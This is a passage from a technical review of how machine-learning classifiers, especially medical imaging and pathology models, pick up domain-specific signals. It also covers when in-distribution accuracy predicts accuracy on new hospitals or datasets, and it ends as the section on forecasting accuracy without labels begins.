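When the rates were equal, internal AUROC almost matched external AUROC. Every imbalance raised the internal figure and lowered the external one. The gaps between the two are well supported statistically for the four unbalanced sets. The decline within the Indiana column is less certain because Indiana had only 39 positive images. The 95% interval is 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest value in that column and 0.645 to 0.819 for the highest.

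A domain can also be a department within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the visible differences between the two sets of images only when they later looked through them by hand.

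### Medical centres in current foundation models

Many medical classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images. Developers use its activations as features and train a small classifier on them. So far, training the foundation model on more varied images has not removed traces of the hospital where an image was taken from these features.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten public models on 2,000 tissue patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. A linear classifier on the models' features identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. The paper also examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the majority label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. If centre had no effect,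 the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer would come from the patch's own centre 20% of the time. For the model Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) reports robustness deficits in all 20 models tested on PathoROB, a larger benchmark covering 34 centres. Its datasets balance tissue classes across centres, so differences in label frequency cannot explain why the models' features reveal the centre. Those features identified the centre with 88 to 98% accuracy, according to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, a notice on the version published in June 2026. In one case a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate that patch's hospital with healthy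 tissue. Larger models trained on more diverse data did best.

Features for chest X-rays also encode the domain. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a linear classifier picked the right scanner manufacturer out of 15 for 85.7% of images, and the right institution out of 37 for 46.6%.

These figures show that the information is present, but not that it does harm. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) attributes a loss of accuracy in almost all of its out-of-distribution tasks to institution-specific information in pathology features. But a new institution differs from the training institutions in many ways at once, so a drop in accuracy there does not by itself identify the cause.

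### Probes for language proficiency

The same problem can affect linear probes on language models. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) asked whether such models represent how well a learner writes, independently of the language. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, each labelled with a level on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They used five kinds of probe, some linear and some not, to predict the level from the activations of seven embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers.

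The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large mistakes more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement with the human-assigned levels and 0 for chance-level agreement. A baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

| | Held-out essays from the same nine collections | A collection absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
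| Surface baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |

On new collections, the probes lost about 35% of their score and the baseline about 25%, so the probes' lead shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. That is a small gain, given that the probes rely on a model with up to eight billion parameters and the baseline uses three counts that a word processor can produce.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suspect that the probes relied on language and topic. The label frequencies make this possible. Of the 806 Italian essays, two are at level B2 and none is higher, whereas 76% of the essays in one English collection are at B2 or above. A probe that recognises Italian can therefore rule out the top levels without judging the writing. But the paper did not test this explanation directly, and there are others. The levels come from different sources, ranging from averaged expert ratings to the course a student had enrolled in,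 so the same essay might get different labels in two collections. Kappa also tends to be lower where the levels vary little, as in the Italian collection.

Some essay-scoring probes don't fail this way. The same paper cites Chi and colleagues (2026), whose probes reached a kappa of about 0.67 on essay questions left out of training. Those essays all came from similar groups of American students, so there were fewer group differences that the probes could have learned to rely on.

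### How to detect a domain-encoding feature

The most common test is to train a classifier to predict the domain from the features. High accuracy means the features contain domain information, but not that the label classifier uses it. It may also reveal little about the model, because the raw input may already contain the same information. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, predicted the scanning site from the features of brain MRI networks and scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features from a network trained on about 41,000 brain scans scored 0.948, and those from an untrained copy with random weights scored 0.956. The raw scans, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 values and not passed through any network, scored 0.95. Rahbar therefore recommends reporting results for the untrained network and the raw input alongside every such test.

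A domain classifier may also succeed by using features that are valid evidence of the disease. In the two-hospital example, a feature that detected the disease perfectly would also help to guess the hospital, since 89% of ill patients come from A. Comparing ill patients only with ill patients, and healthy only with healthy, removes this effect. Features can still mislead when the domain classifier's accuracy is low. A linear domain classifier can miss information that a more flexible one would find, and neither can find a property that is the same in all the source hospitals but different in a new one.

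Another test is to evaluate the classifier within each domain separately. This takes no new data or training, and it would have revealed the problem with both the classifier that uses only the scanner (an AUROC of 0.5 instead of 0.75) and the inflated figure in the X-ray study. But it misses the problem with the classifier that combines the blood test and the scanner. The scanner never varies within hospital A or B, so it can't affect the ranking there, and the classifier scores 0.70 in both. In a third hospital with mixed scanners, it scores only 0.60. The test is also weaker when a domain has unrecorded subdivisions, such as the two departments at Mount Sinai, where recognising the department would still have raised the within-hospital AUROC.

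A developer can also rebalance the labels, so that every domain has the same disease rate, and retrain. If internal performance drops a lot, as it did from 0.899 to 0.739 between the most skewed and the balanced X-ray sets, the classifier had been using the domain. Rebalancing also partly corrects the problem, but it can discard a lot of data. To bring A down to B's rate of 5% by discarding patients, a developer would keep only about 32 of A's 400 ill patients. Giving more weight to the rare combinations of domain and label avoids discarding anyone, but it relies heavily on the 50 ill patients from B. Both methods can balance only domains that someone has recorded.

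Some misleading features pass all of these tests. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which are used to treat a collapsed lung, so they often appear in X-rays of patients with the condition. A network that detects the tube may perform well in every hospital but still miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

### Removing domain information

One remedy is adversarial removal, which strips information about the domain from the features during training. An encoder network turns each input into a representation, from which one classifier learns to predict the label and another learns to predict the domain. The encoder learns to improve the label classifier's predictions and worsen the domain classifier's. If the encoder succeeds completely, its representation has the same distribution in every domain.

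When label frequencies differ, complete success destroys information about the label. Return to hospitals A and B, and suppose that the input contains a perfect indicator of the disease. Because the indicator is positive for 40% of patients at A and 5% at B, it reveals something about the hospital, and the encoder has to blur it. Once the representation has the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses it must flag the same share $f$ of patients at each. Its error at a hospital is at least the difference between the share it flags and the share who are ill, so

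$$\text{error}_A+\text{error}_B \;\ge\; |f-0.40|+|f-0.05| \;\ge\; 0.35 .$$

The average error is thus at least 17.5%, whereas it would have been zero with the untouched indicator. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved a general form of this result in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*. The sum of the errors in two domains has a lower bound that rises with the difference between their label frequencies, and the bound weakens only to the extent that the representation still differs between the domains. A developer can avoid this problem by balancing the labels first, or by requiring only that the representations of ill patients match across hospitals and that those of healthy patients do too. Both methods require labels from every domain, and a new hospital usually lacks them.

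Other methods remove domain information after training. Rahbar repeatedly trained a linear classifier to predict the site and deleted the feature directions it relied on. At the network's last stage, this lowered the site score from 0.94 to 0.066. Balanced accuracy for predicting patients' sex at sites left out of training rose from 0.580 to 0.626, which was not a significant gain. For outlining brain structures, deletion at all five stages of the network reduced the overlap with the reference outlines, where 1 is perfect, from 0.84 to 0.18. Deleting equally many random directions left it at 0.83, so the directions that encoded the site also encoded anatomy. Before deletion, the model had reached 0.84 on new sites after training on only two, so the strong site signal had done little damage in this task.

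de Jong and colleagues expected this kind of entanglement. Patients differ between centres, so the directions for centre and for disease are unlikely to be independent, and they doubt that anyone can remove the first afterwards without touching the second.

Retraining the foundation model seems more promising. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) further trained ten pathology models to be less sensitive to scanner and stain. The average PathoROB robustness index, which is higher when the closeness of patches depends more on tissue type than on medical centre, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before the extra training, Phikon-v2's features clustered patches partly by centre and not at all by the presence of tumour. Afterwards they clustered patches by tumour and hardly by centre, even though none of the five centres had supplied data for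 the extra training. Average scores on two sets of prediction tasks also rose slightly, from 0.398 to 0.411 and from 54.9 to 56.6. The team works at Waiv, which releases two of the improved models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reported a higher index for every model tested, with increases of 0.048 to 0.366. However, the index measures how the features are arranged, and a higher value does not show how accurate a tumour classifier will be at a new hospital.

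### Retraining only the last layer

A network can learn the stable features and still give poor answers if its last layer gives more weight to the spurious ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this often happens. One of their tests uses photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of water birds appear on water and 95% of land birds on land, so standard training produces a network that relies on the background. The researchers froze everything except the last layer, which is a linear classifier on the network's final activations, and refitted that layer on a small set in which each kind of bird was equally common on each background. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background rose from about 75% to about 93%, which shows that the network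 had already learned the features for recognising the bird.

In the two-hospital example, the same procedure would refit the weights for the blood test and the scanner on data in which hospitals A and B have equal disease rates. The weight on the scanner would fall to zero, and the AUROC at the third hospital, which has mixed scanners, would rise from 0.60 to 0.70.

A follow-up by Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared networks trained in the plain way with networks trained by methods designed to resist spurious features, after refitting the last layer of both. The features from plain training were highly competitive, which implies that much of the problem lies in how a classifier weights its features. Architecture and pretraining data also affected feature quality considerably.

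Refitting works only for a spurious feature that the developer knows about, because someone must collect labelled examples in which the feature doesn't predict the label. Refitting on ordinary source data would favour the wrong weights again, as in the 85%/95% example. For pathology models, Kömen and colleagues tried several corrections that leave the foundation model unchanged. These considerably reduced the errors caused by differences between medical centres, without eliminating them. People can also pick out irrelevant features by eye, as some have done with sparse autoencoders.

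### When the domain is worth knowing

If a classifier will serve only hospitals A and B, and their disease rates stay at 40% and 5%, using the hospital as a predictor is correct. A radiologist who reads both hospitals' X-rays from one shared queue should look at A's patients first, other things being equal, and the pooled AUROC of 0.83 accurately describes how well the classifier ranks that queue. The figure is misleading only when it is used to predict performance at a hospital outside the pool or to measure how well the classifier reads an X-ray.

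Interpreting a measurement can also require knowing the domain. If one laboratory reports glucose in milligrams per decilitre and another in millimoles per litre, a value of 10 represents a very different concentration in each, and a classifier that cannot tell the laboratories apart will make mistakes on data from both.

For disease rates, a developer can keep the benefit without the hidden dependence by training the classifier on balanced data, so that it learns only the medical evidence. Each hospital then multiplies the resulting odds by its own odds of disease. A positive blood test multiplies the odds by 2.33. At A this raises the odds of illness from 0.667 to 1.56, a 61% chance, and at B from 0.053 to 0.12, or 11%. A third hospital where 20% of patients are ill would start from odds of 0.25 and get 37%. This requires a reasonable estimate of the local rate, and a blood test that behaves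 the same way there as at A and B.

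## When does in-distribution accuracy predict out-of-distribution accuracy?

ID accuracy is the easiest predictor of OOD accuracy to obtain, since developers measure it anyway. It predicted OOD accuracy poorly in the two-feature example and for the pooled X-ray network. But it predicts well on many image datasets, where OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy along a nearly perfect line across hundreds of classifiers.

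### Accuracy on the line

The work that gave this pattern its name, *Accuracy on the Line*, appeared in 2021. The researchers trained many classifiers on the same source data, tested each one in the source and in a target domain, and plotted one point per classifier. The points lay close to a straight line after a probit transform of both accuracies:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})\;\approx\;a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+b .$$

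Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)$ is 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point of accuracy is harder to gain.

With a slope $a$ of 0.9 and an intercept $b$ of −0.5, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy gets 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.65, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 74%. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy gets 0.9 × 1.64 − 0.5 = 0.98, which corresponds to 84%. The second classifier's ID accuracy is five points higher and its OOD accuracy ten points higher, but its OOD accuracy is still 11 points below its ID accuracy.

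The experiments covered more than 3,000 trained models. Some of the fits are below, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for:

| Source | Target | $R^2$ | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a later re-creation of the dataset | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photos from another collection | 0.991 | 949 |
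| CIFAR-10 | The same test photos with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-created test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained networks | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photos, networks trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 0.536 | 63 |

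On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the data only moved it along the line. This regularity is much stronger than the bound of Ben-David and colleagues implies, since the bound allows two classifiers with equal ID accuracy to have very different accuracy on the target distribution.

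A classifier's effective robustness is its distance from the line, measured in OOD accuracy:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))+b\big).$$

On the line above, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy and 80% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of about 6 points. One with 95% ID accuracy and 84% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of zero, despite its higher OOD accuracy, because the line predicts 84% at that ID accuracy. The measure separates training methods that help specifically under shift from those that just produce a better classifier. Pretraining on ImageNet put networks on a different line for the wildlife photos, but not for CIFAR-10 or the satellite images.

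A hospital can't use such a line to predict a classifier's accuracy on its own data without knowing $a$ and $b$. Estimating them requires a set of classifiers already tested on labelled data from that hospital, although a related pattern, agreement on the line, sometimes makes it possible to estimate them without labels. Ranking candidate classifiers is easier because it requires only that the slope is positive and the scatter small.

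The 2021 work also reported exceptions. On the WILDS tumour data, classifiers with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining removed this spread, but strong data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced it. The linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy also did not hold for CIFAR-10 photos with added random noise.

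### The same classifiers can give a rising or a falling line

Mania and Sra explained why out-of-distribution accuracy rises linearly with in-distribution accuracy using two conditions, summarised by Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. The first is that examples have similar probabilities of occurring in both domains. The second is that a classifier rarely gets an example right that a more accurate classifier gets wrong. If the better classifier gets right nearly every example that the weaker one does, it will stay ahead on almost any mixture of the same examples.

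The 85%/95% example breaks both conditions. Consider a family of classifiers that follow the spurious feature on a randomly chosen share $r$ of inputs and the stable feature on the rest. Their ID accuracy is $85+10r$ percent. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in $q$ percent of target cases, their OOD accuracy is $85+(q-85)r$ percent. Each point of ID accuracy gained by relying more on the spurious feature therefore changes OOD accuracy by

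$$\frac{q-85}{10}\ \text{points}.$$

In the target where the spurious feature agrees with the label in 97% of cases, this raises OOD accuracy by 1.2 points. Where they agree in 85%, OOD accuracy stays the same, and where they agree in 10%, it falls by 7.5 points. The line slopes downwards whenever the spurious feature becomes less reliable than the stable one, even if its correlation with the label does not reverse.

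The classifiers in this family differ only in how much they rely on the spurious feature. Real classifiers also differ in how well they detect every feature, and detecting features better usually raises accuracy in both domains. Whether out-of-distribution accuracy rises or falls with in-distribution accuracy depends on which kind of difference dominates among the plotted classifiers.

### Inverse correlations within a single network

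A large study by Wenzel and colleagues found several patterns across datasets, including some where OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy and others where models with similar ID accuracy differed in OOD accuracy. It found no trade-off in which better ID accuracy went with worse OOD accuracy, but Teney and colleagues suspected that the selection of models had hidden this trade-off.

They tested this on the tumour data. They took ten copies of a DenseNet-121 image network that differed only in the random seed of their original training, and froze everything except the last layer. They then refitted that layer in each copy with ten new seeds, for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 1,000 plainly trained classifiers. To cover a wider range, they repeated the refitting with a method that trains 24 last layers side by side and penalises any two that respond to the same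 directions in feature space. This gave another 24,000 classifiers.

Training a single copy of the network for more epochs tended to raise its ID accuracy slightly and lower its OOD accuracy. This trend was clearer for some copies than for others, and the plainly trained classifiers covered only a narrow range of ID accuracies. The trend was much easier to see among the diverse classifiers, where OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the best classifier for the new hospital was not the best one for the old hospitals.

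The researchers then replotted only the plainly trained classifiers with ten epochs, combining all ten copies in one plot. The falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of classifiers with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy, the pattern Wenzel and colleagues had reported for other data. Fixing the number of epochs had removed the variation that produced the trade-off, and pooling the copies had added much larger differences unrelated to it.

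Inverse correlations also appeared in four of five further datasets. In one, a small BERT model assigned abstracts of scientific preprints to 172 categories, and the source and target data came from different periods. The researchers compared plain training with class balancing, two ways of blending training examples, and a correction for label shift, using ten seeds for each method and recording results at every epoch. Higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy, both across methods and within each one. The inverse correlation is less surprising in another of the four, the set of birds on artificial backgrounds, because its designers built the conflict between ID and OOD accuracy into the data, and the OOD measure was accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.

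In such cases, a developer who keeps the epoch with the highest ID accuracy will miss the classifier that is most accurate on the target distribution. But the developer can't use this finding alone to choose a better one, because many classifiers with lower ID accuracy are also less accurate on the target. Finding the best classifier would require labelled target data or some other knowledge of the shift.

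### Noisy labels and nuisance features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data can cause a falling line even without a spurious feature, if the input contains nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. They prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's OOD error under certain conditions on the label noise and these features, and they report the effect in synthetic and real datasets.

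A linear example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose one main feature contributes +1 or −1 to the score, always with the correct sign. The input also has 10,000 nuisance features, which vary around zero with a standard deviation of only 0.05 in the source. Some training examples are mislabelled, and the classifier fits them anyway, which requires using the nuisance features to move their scores from +1 to −1 or the reverse. With 10,000 features, each example has a nearly unique pattern of nuisance values, so small weights on that pattern are enough to move its score and hardly affect other examples.

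With 25 mislabelled examples, these weights shift the score of a new source example by about 0.1, far too little to outweigh the main feature, so ID accuracy is almost 100%. If the nuisance features have a standard deviation of 1 in the target, for instance because of a different scanner, the same weights shift scores by about 2 and the classifier gets 31% of examples wrong. A training set four times as large with the same rate of wrong labels has 100 mislabelled examples to fit, which raises the target error to 40%. If the extra data also help the classifier use the main feature better, ID accuracy rises while OOD accuracy falls.

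Sanyal and colleagues also find that larger datasets do not solve the problem and may make it worse. They add that spurious features can worsen it, because when a classifier relies on a simple shortcut, the more complex features it neglects can also act as nuisance features.

### A rising total can hide a falling part

The relation between ID and OOD accuracy can also differ between parts of the same target domain. Suppose that classifier B has a higher ID accuracy than classifier A, and that the target has two groups of examples:

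| | Share of the target | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Smaller group | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Whole target | 100% | 67% | 73% |

A plot of total accuracy shows B ahead in both domains, although B is 15 points worse on nearly a third of the target. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched common benchmarks for such groups. The groups are usually unlabelled, so they have to be identified from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

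Their method, OODSelect, starts with many classifiers trained on the same source. For each classifier, the researchers record its ID accuracy and whether it gets each target example right. They then look for a subset of $S$ examples on which accuracy is as negatively correlated with ID accuracy as possible. Trying every subset is out of the question, so each example $j$ gets a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise

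$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2 .$$

The first term is the correlation across classifiers, with accuracies on the probit scale and the OOD accuracy computed on the weighted examples. The second keeps the subset close to the desired size. The table gives the largest subset the researchers found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

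| Task | Target domain | Target examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any finding on a chest X-ray | A fifth collection of X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | Comments about other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour in tissue | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photos (VLCS) | Another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour in tissue | Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
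| Wildlife | Another camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects (PACS) | Sketches instead of photos or paintings | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Only the X-ray subset exceeds half of its target set. For the comments, the next size the researchers tried was 50,000, where the correlation was already back at 0.98, so the true limit lies between the previous size and 50,000.

### Would any search find such subsets?

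One objection is that a search over more than 50,000 examples will always find a subset on which accuracy correlates negatively with ID accuracy. This is correct if the subset is evaluated on the same classifiers used to find it. Suppose that 1,000 classifiers answer 20,000 examples in a way that is unrelated to their ID accuracy. By chance, success on a single example will still have a correlation of roughly ±0.03 with ID accuracy. If we select the 10,000 examples with negative correlations, these small correlations add up while the remaining noise averages out. Accuracy on the subset then has a correlation of about −0.9 with ID accuracy.

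On 1,000 new classifiers, the same subset would show a correlation near zero. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of their classifiers to find each subset and 20% to choose among settings, and reported correlations for the remaining 20%. They also compared each subset with equally large sets of random examples and of the examples that classifiers most often got wrong. For the chest X-rays, the correlations were:

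| Examples | OODSelect | Random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Chance cannot explain correlations this strong on classifiers that were not used in the search. Classifiers with similar architectures might share chance errors, so the researchers also searched with some architecture families, such as ResNets, and tested on others, such as vision transformers. The negative correlations became weaker but did not disappear.

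The comparison with difficult examples is less decisive. The correlation for the 1,000 hardest X-rays is 0.00, probably because nearly every classifier gets all of them wrong, so accuracy barely varies between classifiers. For the 10,000 hardest, some negative correlation appears. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the effect, but not a correlation of −0.99.

Most of the results hold under rank correlation, which uses only the order of the classifiers and so limits the influence of a few extreme ones. The exception is subsets of 500 to 1,000 patches from hospital 5, where the ordinary correlation is between −0.81 and −0.87 but the rank correlation is about +0.35. A few unusual classifiers must have produced the negative correlation.

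These controls show that the subsets are real for classifiers trained on the same source data, but they don't identify the cause. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images have a label for other pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs), compared with 61% in the whole target set, and the proportions of sexes and races also differ. The share without any finding is almost the same, 39% compared with 38%, so label frequency is not the explanation. Spurious features may be the cause, but the X-ray collections also follow different annotation guidelines. If two hospitals label the same image differently, a classifier that has learned the source's convention better will appear less accurate on those images. Automatic descriptions of the photo subsets, such as "motion blur" or "extreme weather conditions", were too inconsistent to determine the cause.

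Vision-language models, which classify images from a text description of each class without training on the source, showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected subsets. The researchers warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the source may be as unfamiliar to these models as the target, or both may have been in their training data.

Salaudeen and colleagues write in one version of the abstract that the line "is often an artifact" of aggregation, and in the conference proceedings that it "can be" one. The results support the weaker wording. A rising line correctly describes average accuracy over the whole target set, so a developer who cares only about that average can rely on it. The same trend may not hold for a particular group of patients. OODSelect needs target labels to find the groups, so it can explain a failure but can't be used to forecast it.

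### Can a benchmark with a rising line test for spurious features?

When the best classifier in the source domain is also the best in the target, relying on spurious features appears to have done no harm. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to flawed benchmarks rather than to spurious features being rare in practice. If the target domain largely preserves the source's spurious relations, a classifier can use them and still do well, so the benchmark cannot distinguish it from a classifier that ignores them.

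*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls a benchmark misspecified if classifiers that use every correlation in the training data still generalise well to its target. The paper derives a necessary and sufficient condition for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and finds that accuracy on the line disappears when the condition holds. An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives such a condition in words, requiring that the non-causal correlations in the source be reversed in the target, or weak enough relative to the noise there.

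In the 85%/95% example, the condition amounts to $q<85$. The classifier with the highest source accuracy is then less accurate in the target than one that follows the stable feature. With $q=97$, the same classifier is more accurate in both domains, and a developer would learn nothing about what happens when the spurious relation fails.

The researchers applied their test to image datasets from WILDS and from DomainBed, a collection of benchmarks for training methods aimed at domain shift. Most of the datasets showed the line and therefore failed. The researchers recommend finding more datasets that pass by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that changed the relation between features and labels. Colored MNIST can meet the condition by design if its target data reverse the relation between colour and digit. The tumour data and the preprint abstracts are plausible candidates,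 given the results of 2021 and of Teney and colleagues, but the lack of a line doesn't prove that they pass, because noise in training can scatter the points even if no spurious feature changes.

Whether in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can also depend on which domain is the target. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers found spurious correlations in Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. Yet in the OODSelect experiments, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 for one choice of target groups from the same dataset.

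A line is evidence of a harmless shift only if the plotted classifiers differ in what they rely on. In the two-feature example, suppose that the spurious feature agrees with the label in 70% of target cases, so that the condition holds. Suppose also that every plotted classifier follows this feature, and that they differ only in how often they misread it. A classifier that never misreads it has an accuracy of 95% in the source and 70% in the target, while one that misreads it in a fifth of cases has 77% and 62%. The line through them rises, even though relying on this feature is a mistake. Adding a classifier that follows the stable feature would reveal the mistake, because it reaches 85% in both domains and so lies far above the line. A benchmark on which all existing classifiers fall on a line may therefore still be a fair test of a method that makes classifiers rely on something else.

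A benchmark that is misspecified for this purpose can still be useful for another. If next year's satellite images will differ from this year's in the same mild way as in the past, the positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is the relevant evidence, and it is sensible to choose the classifier with the highest ID accuracy.

### How the choice of classifiers shapes the line

A high $R^2$ often comes from comparing very different classifiers. A developer usually has to choose between similar ones, and the line is much less useful for that. Suppose that individual classifiers scatter around the line with slope 0.9 and intercept −0.5, with a standard deviation of 2 points of OOD accuracy. The line predicts a difference of 14 points between classifiers with ID accuracies of 80% and 90%, so the second will practically always do better in the target. If the ID accuracies are 90% and 91%,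 the predicted difference is 1.7 points, and the second classifier does better only about 72% of the time.

Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested 3,000 closely related vision transformers, which are image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of small patches. They sampled 1,000 designs of different width and depth from each of three size classes and evaluated them on ImageNet and eight shifted datasets. Within a size class, the gap between the best and worst designs averaged 1.39 points for ID accuracy and 3.80 points for OOD accuracy, with OOD gaps of up to 11.85 points for some shifts. In the smallest class, designs within 1.06 points of each other on ImageNet were up to 9.79 points apart on ImageNet-D, a set of synthetic images.

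Ho and colleagues conclude that ID accuracy is not a very good indicator of OOD accuracy for these networks. They also tried nine methods that score a design without training it. Counting a network's parameters predicted OOD accuracy better than the more complex of these scores. The study has two limitations. The reported gap is between the best and worst of 1,000 designs, and most pairs are much closer together. Also, all designs in a size class took their weights from one large shared network, so they may behave differently from independently trained models.

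Including failed classifiers, by contrast, can make a line look better than it is. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, found this with census data from five US states and Puerto Rico, used to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year. They turned each row into a sentence, had a language model convert it into a list of numbers (a text embedding), and trained classifiers on the embeddings. They compared these classifiers with ones trained on the original table under the same settings, 4,615 configurations in all.

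Many of the classifiers trained on embeddings collapsed, meaning that they gave every person the same answer. A collapsed classifier's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right, so all classifiers that collapse to the same answer share one point on the plot. Suppose 20 working classifiers have accuracies around 80% in the source and 75% in the target, with the two accuracies varying independently by about 2 points. Another 20 always answer "under $50,000", which is right for 60% of people in the source and 50% in the target. A line through all 40 has an $R^2$ of about 0.97 because of the gap between the working and collapsed classifiers. That gap is obvious without the line, and the line doesn't help in choosing among the working classifiers.

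Mattioli and colleagues recommend counting collapsed classifiers, which give everyone the same answer, before trusting a linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. They also recommend plotting macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores. A collapsed classifier that is right for 60% of people has a macro F1 of only 0.375.

A similar effect may explain a contradiction in the tumour data. The 2021 experiments found no clear linear relationship, whereas the OODSelect experiments, with 944 classifiers and hospital 4 as the target, found a correlation of 0.99. The rank correlation for the same classifiers was only 0.81. A group of very poor classifiers could produce this gap by widening the range of accuracies, which would raise the linear correlation without helping to rank the good classifiers. The two sets of experiments also used different classifiers and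 may have used different target hospitals, so a developer can't use either result to judge how well ID accuracy would rank candidate classifiers for another hospital.

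## Can accuracy on a new domain be forecast without its labels?

A hospital that installs a classifier soon has predictions for thousands of local patients, long before anyone has checked them. Most classifiers also output a probability for each label, and the highest probability for an input is the classifier's confidence on that input. The simplest forecast of accuracy is the average confidence on inputs from the new domain. If the average is 82%, the forecast accuracy is 82%.

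This forecast is correct if the classifier is calibrated on the target domain, which means that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Deep networks are often overconfident even on the source domain. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out source data. In tests by Garg and colleagues on natural shifts from ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the forecast's average error from 18.1 to 6.0 percentage points. But a network calibrated on the source domain often becomes overconfident in a new one.

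A variant called difference of confidences subtracts the drop in average confidence from in-distribution accuracy. If in-distribution accuracy is 90% and average confidence falls from 95% to 85% on the new domain, the forecast is 80%.

### Counting the examples below a threshold

Average thresholded confidence, the method that Garg and colleagues proposed, uses confidence only to sort examples into two groups. Let $s(x)$ be a confidence score, either the highest probability or a quantity (negative entropy) that takes all the probabilities into account. The threshold $t$ is the value at which the share of source examples below it equals the source error. The forecast of target error is the share of target examples below the same threshold:

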